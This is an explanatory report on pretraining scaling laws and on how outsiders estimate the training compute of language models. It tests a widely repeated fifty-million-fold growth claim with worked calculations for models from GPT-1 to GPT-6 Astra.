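# Pretraining scaling laws and the claim that training compute rose fifty-million-fold in five years

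## The reported figure, where it comes from, and the terms needed to check it

Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to experiments, that relate how well a language model predicts text to the model's size, the amount of text it learns from and the amount of arithmetic used to train it, which researchers call training compute. Training compute has grown enormously since 2018, when OpenAI released its first GPT language model, and people often cite this growth as a measure of how fast the field is moving. One such claim is that training compute rose fifty-million-fold in five years.

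The fifty-million-fold figure matches a published estimate, but that estimate covers eight years, from GPT-1 in 2018 to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in 2026. No published source that gives five years has been found. Epoch AI, the research group whose estimates the figure is based on, puts the growth in compute for the largest language models at five times a year since 2020, which is much too slow for a fifty-million-fold rise in five years.

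### The source of the number

The New York Times published the figure on 15 October 2026 in an interactive article by Aatish Bhatia, *What Are Data Centers Doing? A Mind-Boggling Amount of Math*. The Italian weekly Internazionale has a translation, which gives the quantities in billions of billions. The table below gives them in powers of ten. The unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation), a single addition or multiplication.

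| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 2018 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 1 |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | about 5 × 10²¹ | about 300 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | about 140,000 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | more than 1 million |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | almost 10²⁷ | more than 50 million |

The two entries in the last row are consistent. Fifty million times 1.8 × 10¹⁹ is 9 × 10²⁶, so both hold if Astra's total lies between 9 × 10²⁶ and 10²⁷. GPT-1 and GPT-4 are the only two models in the list that are five years apart, and GPT-4 used a little over one million times as much training compute as GPT-1.

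Other writers soon repeated the figure with the same dates. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, an instalment of a newsletter on the AI industry, wrote of fifty million times more math "in eight years". Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un’Ai?* (2026), from the data desk of the newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, gives 2018 as the starting year and credits Epoch AI with the estimates. These reports do not independently confirm the figure, because they all repeat Bhatia, who relies on Epoch AI.

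Bhatia warns that the large AI companies do not publish the details of their training, and Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, notes that OpenAI has not disclosed Astra's size. Epoch AI sorts the estimates in its public database into three confidence classes, which its *Estimation* defines by 90% intervals: a factor of 3 either way for "confident", 10 for "likely" and 31 for "speculative". Its example of a speculative estimate is GPT-4, for which Epoch AI had to rely on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the run. If the Astra estimate belongs in the same class, the 90% interval for the true multiple would run from under two million to well over a billion, even if GPT-1's total were known exactly.

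Estimates also differ for older, better documented models. Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?* uses 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2, less than half of Bhatia's number, and the same 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. The rise from GPT-2 to GPT-4 is therefore about 9,000-fold by its figures and about 4,000-fold by Bhatia's. The release dates are known, so the objection to "five years" does not depend on the compute estimates.

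Bhatia's list also omits some models, including GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argued that GPT-5 was the first in the series to need less compute than its immediate predecessor. Compute did not rise at every step between GPT-1 and Astra, and a multiple calculated from only those two models doesn't show that.

### What a language model learns in training

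A language model takes in text and calculates a probability for everything that could come next. The calculation consists mostly of multiplying and adding, and the numbers it multiplies by are the model's parameters. The number of parameters, written N, is the usual measure of a model's size, and the largest models have trillions. Bhatia compares parameters to knobs that start at random settings, so that the model's first predictions are only guesses.

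Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Three English words make about four tokens on average, according to Our World in Data, which puts GPT-2's training text at 4 billion tokens and GPT-4's at almost 13 trillion. The amount of training data is usually measured in tokens and written D. In compute estimates, D is the total number of tokens the model processes during training, including repeats, so two passes over a trillion tokens give a D of two trillion.

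Pretraining is the first stage of training. The model predicts the next token in a text, and an algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. This repeats over trillions of tokens. Each adjustment to one parameter takes only a few additions and multiplications, but the total compute grows roughly with the number of parameters (N) times the number of training tokens (D), and both are huge. A model ten times as large, trained on ten times the data, needs about a hundred times the compute.

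To measure how well this is going, researchers use the loss. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, where ln is the natural logarithm. A model that was certain and right scores 0. One that gave the right token a probability of one half scores 0.69, and one that gave it one in a hundred scores 4.6. Averaged over a long text, this becomes

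L = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ),

where n is the number of tokens in the text and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token after seeing those before it. Lower is better. The technical name is cross-entropy. Some writers prefer perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.4, which means the model is on average about as unsure as someone choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

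The loss can't fall to zero, because several words would often fit a sentence equally well and the preceding text doesn't determine which one the writer chose. The loss that remains however large the model and its data become is the irreducible loss, E. A scaling law gives the loss as a function of N, D or C, where C is training compute, and the loss approaches E more slowly as scale increases. Since a fixed C can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot, the formula also gives the best split between model size and data, which researchers call compute-optimal.

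To illustrate what a change in loss looks like, Bhatia gave GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3.5 the same opening words, "Albert Einstein is known for". GPT-1 continued with a scene in which a woman called Veronica telephones Albert, who later steps into the shower in his pajamas. GPT-2 wrote something like an encyclopedia entry, but it falsely placed Einstein at the University of Vienna as a student and credited Max Born with special relativity. GPT-3.5's answer was mostly sensible. One prompt is weak evidence, and OpenAI changed more than compute between these models. Bhatia concedes that nobody can say exactly how much improvement a given amount of training produces.

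### Operations, and operations per second

Training compute is the total number of operations used in training, measured in FLOP, while a chip's speed is the number of operations it performs per second, measured in FLOP/s. Confusing the two can make a comparison wrong. In *The Exponential Compute Ramp*, Mustafa Suleyman (2026), a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind who now works at Microsoft, imagines a room of people with calculators, where each press of the equals key is one FLOP. The number of presses per second across the room is its speed in FLOP/s, and the total number of presses by the end of the job is the training compute.

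Suleyman gives 989 trillion FLOP/s as the top speed of the H100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. At that speed, one H100 could do all the arithmetic for training GPT-1 in about five hours. Training Astra would take it roughly 30,000 years, so companies divide the work among tens of thousands of chips. Chips don't sustain their top speed, because they spend part of the time waiting for data from memory or from each other. The share of top speed that a training run achieves is its utilization, and Epoch AI gives 30 to 50% as typical of large runs.

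Writers use the notation inconsistently. "FLOPS" with a capital S usually means the speed, while "FLOPs" can be the plural of the total, and Suleyman's essay uses both. In an early analysis of compute trends, OpenAI used the petaflop/s-day, which looks like a speed but is the total from running 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Training GPT-1 took about a fifth of a petaflop/s-day. OpenAI considered the total for a single model the number to follow, because for years researchers could not make many chips work together on the same run, so the speed of one chip or the capacity of the largest data center was a poor guide to how much arithmetic went into one model.

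Chips often perform a multiplication and an addition as one combined step. Epoch AI and OpenAI count that step as two FLOP, but some papers count it as one, so figures from those papers need to be doubled before they go into a ratio with the others. Epoch AI also makes no adjustment for numerical precision. Developers mostly used 32-bit numbers for models trained before 2019 and have since moved to shorter formats that chips can process faster, but a 32-bit operation from 2018 and an 8-bit operation from 2026 each count as one FLOP. This is reasonable for a count of operations, although the two operations are not quite equivalent.

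Numbers this far apart are easier to compare in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. From 1.8 × 10¹⁹ to almost 10²⁷ is about 7.7 orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's error bands are half an order of magnitude for a confident estimate, one for a likely estimate, and one and a half for a speculative estimate. The growth factor expresses the same comparison as an ordinary number, calculated by dividing compute at the end of a period by compute at its start. It doesn't include the length of the period, so people can easily repeat it without the right dates.

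### Which arithmetic counts as training

After pretraining, developers train the model further in a stage called post-training. Much of this is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming exercises, a grader scores the attempts, and the training algorithm makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Reinforcement learning also uses compute, but it does not train the model to predict the next token of ordinary text, so a scaling law for pretraining loss cannot predict how much it improves the model.

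Whether a compute estimate included post-training used to matter little. Epoch AI wrote in 2025 that, until recently, most language models had used about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. That changed around September 2024 with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI estimated that the new post-training methods let developers get the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute, though it warned that this number is rough. It attributes GPT-5's smaller compute to OpenAI's focus on post-training a smaller model.

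OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment work together. Bhatia gives Astra's compute as a total and describes pretraining as only the first phase, so the total most likely includes reinforcement learning. If it does, pretraining compute grew by less than the published multiple, and fifty million is too high to use in a pretraining scaling law. How much too high depends on pretraining's share of the compute, which the published total does not show.

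Epoch AI's documentation is slightly inconsistent about what training compute includes. The guide to its database fields defines it as pretraining plus fine-tuning, which is further training of a pretrained model. Its page on estimation methods mentions pretraining and any pretrained models used as components, but puts fine-tuning in a separate column. The difference is probably negligible for GPT-1 but could be large for a 2026 model, so comparing two entries requires knowing what each includes.

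Under any of these definitions, training compute covers the run that produced the finished model, but not the experiments before it or the computation used to run the model for users afterwards. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, because OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Some cases are unsettled. When a large model writes training text for a smaller one, for example, Epoch AI leaves open whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the larger one.

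### Other large multiples in print

Several published multiples are easy to confuse with the fifty-million-fold figure. OpenAI's analysis using the petaflop/s-day runs from AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, to AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go. Human Progress, quoting the research publisher Our World in Data, also starts from AlexNet but ends with Google's language model Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Suleyman starts earlier, with the small models of 2010.

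| Multiple | From | To | Period | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | AlexNet (2012) | AlphaGo Zero (2017) | under six years | OpenAI |
| almost 10,000 | GPT-2 (2019) | GPT-4 (2023) | four years | Construction Physics |
| more than 50 million | GPT-1 (2018) | GPT-6 Astra (2026) | eight years | Internazionale |
| 100 million | AlexNet (2012) | Gemini 1.0 Ultra (2023) | 11 years | Human Progress |
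| 1 trillion | early deep learning models (2010) | largest models of 2025 | about 15 years | Suleyman |

Such multiples depend heavily on the choice of starting model. OpenAI estimated AlexNet's training compute at about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, based on two graphics cards running for five to six days. If AlexNet were the starting point and the final model stayed the same, Astra's multiple would be nearly two billion, over a period only six years longer. GPT-1's training run was small for a language model, and AlexNet was not a language model. Of the multiples in the table, OpenAI's covers the period closest to five years, and it is less than a hundredth of fifty million.

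The phrase "effective compute" can also cause confusion. In this report it means physical compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that let a model reach the same loss with fewer operations. If methods have become ten times as efficient since some base year, 10²⁵ FLOP today count as 10²⁶ FLOP in that year. Suleyman at one point uses the phrase for the number of operations a machine actually completes, as opposed to its theoretical peak, and later predicts a further thousandfold rise in effective compute by the end of 2028. Between the same two models, effective compute can rise by a far larger multiple than the number of operations. Bhatia's fifty-million-fold figure counts only operations and does not include gains from better methods.

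### Checking a growth claim

A reader who meets such a claim, with or without its dates, can test it from public information. The checks build on one another.

1. Find out which two models the claim compares and when each appeared, and whether the totals include reinforcement learning. Then estimate the compute of the earlier run. Older developers usually published the model's size and data or the chips and time they used, and either pair is enough for a calculation. The chart Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models* marks which totals came from the developer and which are Epoch AI's estimates.
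2. Estimate the later run, which is harder because its developer will probably have published little. The result should be a range. Dividing it by the first estimate gives the growth factor, also as a range.
3. Convert the factor and the dates into a yearly rate, and compare that with the trend for frontier runs, the largest known at their date. Epoch AI draws the line at the top five models by training compute at the time of release. A single pair of models can be a poor guide to the trend if either was unusually small or large for its year.
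4. Ask what model and how much text the later total would imply. A scaling law gives the compute-optimal split, and the token count that comes out of it has to be compatible with the amount of text that exists.
5. Work out how many chips the run would need, for how long, and what they would draw in electricity and cost to buy or rent. If no company had such a cluster at the time, the claimed total is wrong.
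6. If the factor still looks too large, see whether someone has folded algorithmic progress into it. A number that is impossible as a count of operations may be defensible as effective compute, though it is then a claim about something else.

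## Estimating the compute of a documented training run

An outsider can estimate the compute of a documented training run either by counting the operations that training must have needed, given the size of the model and the amount of text, or by working from the number of chips and the time they ran. OpenAI used both methods in its 2018 analysis of compute trends, relying on chip time alone only when a paper gave too little detail about the model for a count. Epoch AI also prefers the count, because using chip time usually requires a guess about utilization.

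### Counting the operations

For a language model, the count comes down to a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens processed in training. Training therefore costs about six operations per parameter per token. Two of them belong to the forward pass, in which the model calculates a prediction, and four to the backward pass, in which the training algorithm works out how to adjust the parameters.

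1. In the forward pass, the chip multiplies an incoming number by the parameter and adds the product to a running sum. That is one multiplication and one addition, or 2N operations per token for the whole model.
2. The backward pass starts from the error in the prediction and goes through the layers in reverse order. At each layer the algorithm calculates how much the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. This takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so another 2N.
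3. The algorithm also calculates how much the loss would change if the inputs to the layer changed. Those inputs are the outputs of the previous layer, and without this result it could not go back any further. This costs 2N again.

The sum is 6N per token, and multiplying by D gives the total. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains the two-to-one ratio of backward-pass to forward-pass compute this way and calls it a heuristic that works reasonably well in practice. The algorithm can skip step 3 for the first layer because no layer comes before it, but this makes little difference in a network with dozens of layers.

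The formula also ignores the operations needed to adjust the parameters. Each adjustment takes a few operations per parameter, but it happens once per batch of text rather than for every token. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) released in 2024, used batches of 16 million tokens in training, so the adjustments added almost nothing to the total compute.

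GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, is an easy example. It has 175 billion parameters, so each token cost 6 × 175 × 10⁹, or about a trillion operations. OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens:

6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists GPT-3's training compute as 3.14 × 10²³ FLOPs, and its figures for seven smaller versions of GPT-3 are all within 2% of 6ND. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the figures probably come from the same formula. For the largest versions of Gopher, Chinchilla and LaMDA, the listed compute equals 6ND to all three digits.

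### What the formula leaves out

6ND is accurate only if every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token. The parameters in the embedding table don't. This table holds a row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary, and a language model begins by looking up each token's row, which involves no arithmetic.

This can matter in a small model. Epoch AI counted the operations of the original transformer, the 2017 translation model whose design nearly all language models have inherited, layer by layer and got 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for a run of 7.5 billion tokens. Putting the model's 213 million parameters into the formula gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸, more than a third too much, mainly because about 62 million of those parameters are in embedding tables. In Llama 3.1 405B, an embedding table accounts for only about half a percent of the parameters.

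Attention causes an error in the other direction. This part of a transformer compares each token with the others in its context, the text the model can take into account at once. The comparisons multiply numbers calculated from the text by each other, so a parameter count doesn't include them, and the compute they need per token rises with the length of the context.

How much they add follows from Epoch AI's formulas for the individual layers. Let *d* be the model's width, meaning how many numbers represent each token inside the network, and L the length of the context in tokens. A typical transformer layer has about 12*d*² parameters, which cost 24*d*² operations per token in the forward pass. The comparisons cost another 4L*d*. The extra share is therefore

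4L*d* / 24*d*² = L / 6*d*.

Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384 and used a context of 8,192 tokens for most of its training, so attention adds about 8% to the 6ND estimate. In its instructions for measuring the speed of its chips on this model, NVIDIA gives 2.17 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for one sequence of 8,192 tokens, 9% more than 6ND gives.

Toward the end of pretraining, Meta lengthened the context to 131,072 tokens. At that length, the same calculation adds about 133% to the estimate, so comparing tokens with each other takes more compute than everything else together. A language model uses only earlier tokens, so leaving out comparisons with later ones would halve these percentages. Attention is a small correction for a model trained mostly on short contexts, but the compute for a long run at the longest contexts has to be calculated separately.

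The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and storing them all takes a great deal of memory. When memory is short, developers discard some or all of these results and calculate them again later. Recalculating everything adds a second forward pass, which raises the compute from six operations per parameter per token to eight.

The larger number, 8, appears in a formula for training time that *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) takes from the developers of Megatron-LM, a software package for training large models: 8 × tokens × parameters, divided by the number of chips and the speed each one achieves. Estimates of C usually leave out repeated work, because it doesn't affect what the model learns and counting it could make the totals for two identical models differ by a third. Meta did not need to recompute anything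 while the context was 8,192 tokens.

The largest correction applies to mixture-of-experts models. Many of their layers consist of parallel blocks called experts, and the model sends each token through only a few of them. The other experts add no compute for that token, so N has to be the number of active parameters, the ones a single token passes through.

Trinity Large, a recent open-weight model, has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists it with 17 trillion training tokens:

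6 × (13 × 10⁹) × (17 × 10¹²) = 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

That is about four times the compute of GPT-3. Trinity Large uses less than a tenth as many parameters for each token, but it was trained on more than fifty times as much data. A model's advertised size can therefore be a very poor guide to its training compute. The same table lists Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters and no experts, at 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, because its developers trained it on 36 trillion tokens.

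### Multiplying chips by time

The second method needs no knowledge of the model:

C = number of chips × training time in seconds × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization.

Papers often report the product of the first two factors in GPU-hours or GPU-days (a GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the kind of chip most developers train on). Eight chips running for 30 days make 240 GPU-days. Estimating the other two factors takes more judgment.

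Manufacturers list a separate peak speed for each number format. The H100's 989 trillion FLOP/s applies to a 16-bit format called BF16, and NVIDIA lists 1,979 trillion for 8-bit numbers. The difference used to be greater. Epoch AI found that the chips researchers used in 2018 had an average peak of about 9 trillion FLOP/s for 32-bit numbers and 110 trillion for 16-bit numbers, so using the wrong format's peak for a model from that year could cause a twelvefold error.

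If a paper doesn't name the number format, Epoch AI suggests assuming 32-bit numbers for work before 2019 and 16-bit numbers for large models from companies after that, since companies have good reason to use the faster format for big runs. Some datasheets also list a higher speed that a chip reaches only if it can skip many of the multiplications. Epoch AI considers that speed irrelevant to training.

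Utilization is harder, because few developers report it. Epoch AI had values for only 22 models when it looked for a trend, and found a slight rise. The published values vary a good deal:

| Model | Utilization |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 25% |
| GShard (Google) | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 38–43% |
| LLaMA 65B (Meta, 2023) | 49% |
| LaMDA (Google) | 56.5% |

OpenAI assumed 33% utilization in 2018. For a large recent run with no reported value, 40% is a sensible choice. If the true value is within Epoch AI's typical range of 30 to 50%, the compute estimate will be at most a third too high or a fifth too low. Not knowing how many chips a developer used creates much more uncertainty.

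A reported utilization is usually calculated from an operation count. For example, *LLaMA: Open and Efficient Foundation Language Models* reports that each chip processed about 380 tokens per second when training the 65B model. At 6 × 65 × 10⁹ operations per token, that is 148 trillion FLOP/s, or 47% of the A100 chip's peak of 312 trillion. Including attention raises it to about 49%. An estimate that uses such a figure is therefore not independent of 6ND. Comparing the two can still expose a mistake in the number of chips, the hours or the tokens, but if the operation count is wrong, both results will be wrong.

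OpenAI's 2018 comparisons are better evidence because it mostly assumed its standard 33% utilization and did not derive the utilization from an operation count. It published both calculations for several models. Among them, VGG recognizes images, as AlexNet does, Seq2Seq translates text, Deep Speech 2 transcribes speech, and Neural Architecture Search automatically searches for good network designs.

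| Model | By counting operations (FLOP) | By chip time (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 5.0 × 10¹⁷ |
| Seq2Seq | 7.3 × 10¹⁸ | 8.1 × 10¹⁸ |
| VGG | 8.5 × 10¹⁸ | 1.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| Deep Speech 2 | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | 2.1 × 10¹⁹ |
| Neural Architecture Search | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 2.8 × 10²¹ |

The largest gap is just under 50%, well within the factor of 2 to 3 OpenAI was aiming for. OpenAI assumed 50% utilization for Deep Speech 2. At 33%, the chip-time result would have been about 1.4 × 10¹⁹, a little over half the count.

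### Llama 3.1 405B by both methods

Few large runs are as well documented as this one. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's Llama team gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) = 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This is also the total that Meta states, so Meta evidently left out attention.

For the chip-time method, the hours are in Meta's description of the model family, which Microsoft Azure's *Meta-Llama-3.1-70B* reproduces. The 405B model took 30.84 million hours on H100 chips, or 1.11 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds. Meta trained on up to 16,384 chips at a time, and if all of them had run throughout, that would come to 78 days. On 16,384 chips with the shorter context, each chip achieved about 400 trillion FLOP/s, so no guess about utilization is necessary:

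(1.11 × 10¹¹) × (400 × 10¹²) = 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The chip-time result is 17% higher than the count. Two known effects account for most of the gap. First, the chips were not always doing useful work. Meta logged 466 interruptions in one 54-day period, mostly due to faulty hardware, and reports that effective training time was over 90% of the total. Assuming 90% lowers the chip-time result to 4.0 × 10²⁵. Second, attention adds 9% to the count by NVIDIA's figure, which raises it to 4.1 × 10²⁵.

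The two results agree to within a few percent, partly by luck. Meta doesn't say whether its achieved speeds count the computation for attention, and its GPU-hours may include some post-training. A discrepancy of 10 or 20% is normal even for a run this well documented, and it makes no difference to a growth factor of thousands or millions.

### GPT-1 by both methods

The discrepancy is much larger for GPT-1, and it affects the fifty-million-fold figure. Bhatia's list puts the model's training compute at 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. OpenAI's 2018 documents imply more than four times as much.

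*Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues) describes GPT-1 in enough detail to count its parameters. The model has 12 layers and a width of 768. At 12 × 768² parameters per layer, the layers hold about 85 million. The vocabulary has roughly 40,000 tokens, so the embedding table adds about 31 million, for a total of 116 million. The embedding table belongs in N here because GPT-1 uses it a second time to calculate the probability of each possible next token, which takes arithmetic.

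The amount of text is less certain. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on BooksCorpus, a collection of more than 7,000 unpublished books, which Radford and colleagues describe as about the same size as a standard dataset of a billion words. The model went through it 100 times. Counting one token per word, D is 100 billion:

6 × (116 × 10⁶) × (100 × 10⁹) = 7.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

With the more usual four tokens for every three words, the result is 9.3 × 10¹⁹.

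OpenAI made the chip-time calculation itself when it announced the model. Training took a month on eight GPUs, each with a peak of 12 trillion FLOP/s, and OpenAI assumed a utilization of 33%:

8 × (30 × 86,400) × (12 × 10¹²) × 0.33 = 8.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

OpenAI's post gives a total of 0.96 petaflop/s-days, or 8.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The post calls the chip a "P600", but the speed fits NVIDIA's Quadro P6000. The actual P600 is about a tenth as fast, so using its peak speed would give a total about ten times too low.

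Both methods therefore put GPT-1 between 7 and 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and 1.8 × 10¹⁹ is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description of the run. If the lower figure were right, the operation count would imply that the model processed only 26 billion tokens, about a quarter of 100 passes through a billion words, and the chip-time method would imply utilization of about 7%. The gap is also larger than the factor of 3 that Epoch AI allows for the estimates it labels "confident". OpenAI's figure is the better one to use unless someone shows that its account of the run is wrong.

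If GPT-1 took 8.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and the estimate for GPT-6 Astra is unchanged, the multiple between them falls from more than 50 million to between 11 and 12 million. The five-year rise from GPT-1 to GPT-4 falls from more than a million to about 250,000. The fifty-million-fold figure is therefore probably too high even for the eight years it covers, because it relies on too low an estimate for GPT-1 and not because of OpenAI's secrecy about its newest model.

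### Common errors

Many wrong estimates come from correct inputs in the wrong place, and the runs above show how much damage each mistake can do.

Using a chip's peak speed instead of its achieved speed overestimates training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, multiplying the 30.84 million H100 hours by the chip's 16-bit peak speed gives 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, almost three times the correct value. Using the 8-bit peak speed from the datasheet gives nearly six times the correct value.

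**Using total parameters instead of active ones** overstates the compute of a sparse model. With all 400 billion of Trinity Large's parameters, the formula gives 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 31 times too high and slightly more than the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B. The error grows with the ratio of total to active parameters, so it is largest for the sparsest models.

Training compute depends on how many times the model passes over the data. Leaving out GPT-1's 100 passes gives an estimate of 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and raises the multiple from GPT-1 to Astra to more than a billion. The opposite mistake is to multiply by the number of passes when the published token count already includes them.

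A total in FLOP can't be compared directly with a speed in FLOP/s. One comparison that has circulated online sets the roughly 10²³ FLOP used to train GPT-3 against 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the human brain and wrongly concludes that GPT-3 needed ten million times as much compute. At 10¹⁶ operations per second, a brain would perform the 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP of GPT-3's training in about a year.

A compute estimate can be wrong because someone took a figure from the wrong line of the right document. The technology site Notebookcheck reported that Llama 3.1 405B took 39.3 million GPU-hours and 16.55 trillion tokens. The hours are Meta's total for all three models in the family, 27% more than the 405B model used. The token count is the recommended amount under Meta's scaling law for a slightly smaller model of 402 billion parameters, and Meta actually trained on 15.6 trillion. The error is small here because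 the 405B model accounts for most of the family's hours. Using the family total for the 8B model, which took 1.46 million hours, would inflate the compute 27-fold.

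## Estimating runs whose makers publish little

OpenAI has not disclosed how many parameters GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra have or how many tokens they were trained on, so outsiders cannot count the operations used to train them. They can still estimate the total by multiplying chips by time if someone reveals the hardware and the dates. Otherwise, they try to infer a model's size from the price and speed of the service, or its training compute from its test scores. These inferences are much less reliable, and a disclosure by Anthropic in December 2026 suggests how far off they can be.

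### GPT-4 from leaked figures

The research firm SemiAnalysis studied leaked data which suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* With the A100's peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s, 95 days and a utilization of one third,

25,000 × (95 × 86,400) × (312 × 10¹²) × 0.33 = 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

which is the figure in Bhatia's list. The days hardly matter here. Combining the leaked range with a utilization of 30 to 50% gives anything from 1.8 to 3.4 × 10²⁵, so if the leak is accurate, the estimate is good to within a factor of 2.

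Epoch AI gives its GPT-4 estimate a much wider "speculative" margin to allow for the possibility that the leak is wrong, which the arithmetic wouldn't reveal. An estimate can still be labeled "confident" without a reported utilization value, because utilization typically falls within a narrow range. For MedBERT, a medical language model, Epoch AI suggests the intermediate label "likely". Its developers reported training on one V100 chip for a week but not the number format, which could change the compute estimate by a factor of 4.

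The label also covers a model's parameter count and dataset size, and it reflects whichever value is least certain, so a "speculative" model may have a fairly reliable compute estimate. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the labels have represented 90% intervals since June 2024. Even if Epoch AI judges its uncertainty perfectly, about one true value in ten will fall outside the stated margin.

### GPT-6 Astra from reported hardware

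Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told the newsletter Stratechery that Astra was the company's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*. Huang, who heads Nvidia, gave about the same number and said the chips were Grace Blackwell. PC Gamer at one point gives Huang's figure as 100,000 server racks, which would make the cluster 72 times too large because each rack holds 72 GPUs.

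The length of the run is press conjecture. The Argentine news site Infobae places the run at OpenAI's Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, and gives its length as 90 to 120 days, without a source. It also gives a cost of $500 million to $1 billion, which it calculated from that length and an assumed price of $2.50 to $3.50 per GPU-hour. Dividing the cost by that price to estimate chip time would therefore only recover the assumed length.

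A Blackwell chip has a 16-bit peak of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Taking 100,000 chips, 100 days and 40% utilization,

100,000 × (100 × 86,400) × (2.5 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 = 8.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

This estimate is close to the published "almost 10²⁷", but the match is weak confirmation because Epoch AI may well have started from the same reports about the chips. At the estimated rate, the cluster would complete GPT-4's training in about two and a half days.

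The next table changes one input at a time. The 90- and 120-day rows come from Infobae's range. The rows for 60 days, 180 days and 130,000 chips only illustrate how wrong the reports might be.

| Input changed | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| None | 8.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 60 days | 5.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 90 days | 7.8 × 10²⁶ |
| 120 days | 1.0 × 10²⁷ |
| 180 days | 1.6 × 10²⁷ |
| 30% utilization | 6.5 × 10²⁶ |
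| 50% utilization | 1.1 × 10²⁷ |
| 130,000 chips | 1.1 × 10²⁷ |
| 8-bit arithmetic at twice the peak speed | 1.7 × 10²⁷ |

With Infobae's dates and the usual range of utilization, the estimates run from 5.8 × 10²⁶ to 1.3 × 10²⁷. Errors in the duration and the number format would move the total furthest outside that range. OpenAI may also have used fewer chips for part of the run, as Meta probably did with Llama 3.1 405B, in which case all these totals are too high.

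This result is compatible with an earlier forecast by Josh You of Epoch AI, who told Transformer that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 200,000 GPUs. OpenAI reports using half that many, but its GPUs were Blackwell chips, and the standard chip at the time of the forecast was the H100. By peak speed, 100,000 Blackwell chips equal about 250,000 H100s.

Bhatia's wording suggests that the estimate includes reinforcement learning, but no published statement confirms it. The hardware reports are also inconclusive. Brockman spoke of a "run", and according to PC Gamer's summary, a big part of the compute goes to safety and alignment, much of which normally happens after pretraining. A chip-time estimate counts everything the chips did during the assumed period. If half of the 100 days went to reinforcement learning, pretraining used 4.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If reinforcement learning came after the 100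 days, the total is higher than 8.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

### Price and speed as clues to size

When a laboratory keeps its hardware secret too, the public price of its model is one of the few numbers left. Generating a token takes about two operations for each active parameter. If a chip costs *r* dollars a second and achieves *s* operations a second, a token costs the company about

2N*r* / *s* dollars.

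An outsider can guess the company's profit margin, subtract it from the price and solve for N. Speed is another clue, because a larger model is usually slower on the same hardware. The chips have to read the active parameters from memory as they generate text.

A model's price does not reliably indicate how many active parameters it has, because price also reflects how many customers share a chip and what they are willing to pay. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Astra. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts this at 2.5 times the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous flagship, but Astra may not have 2.5 times as many active parameters. OpenAI also sells a fast mode of Astra, at up to twice the speed for twice the price, and the model is the same size in both modes.

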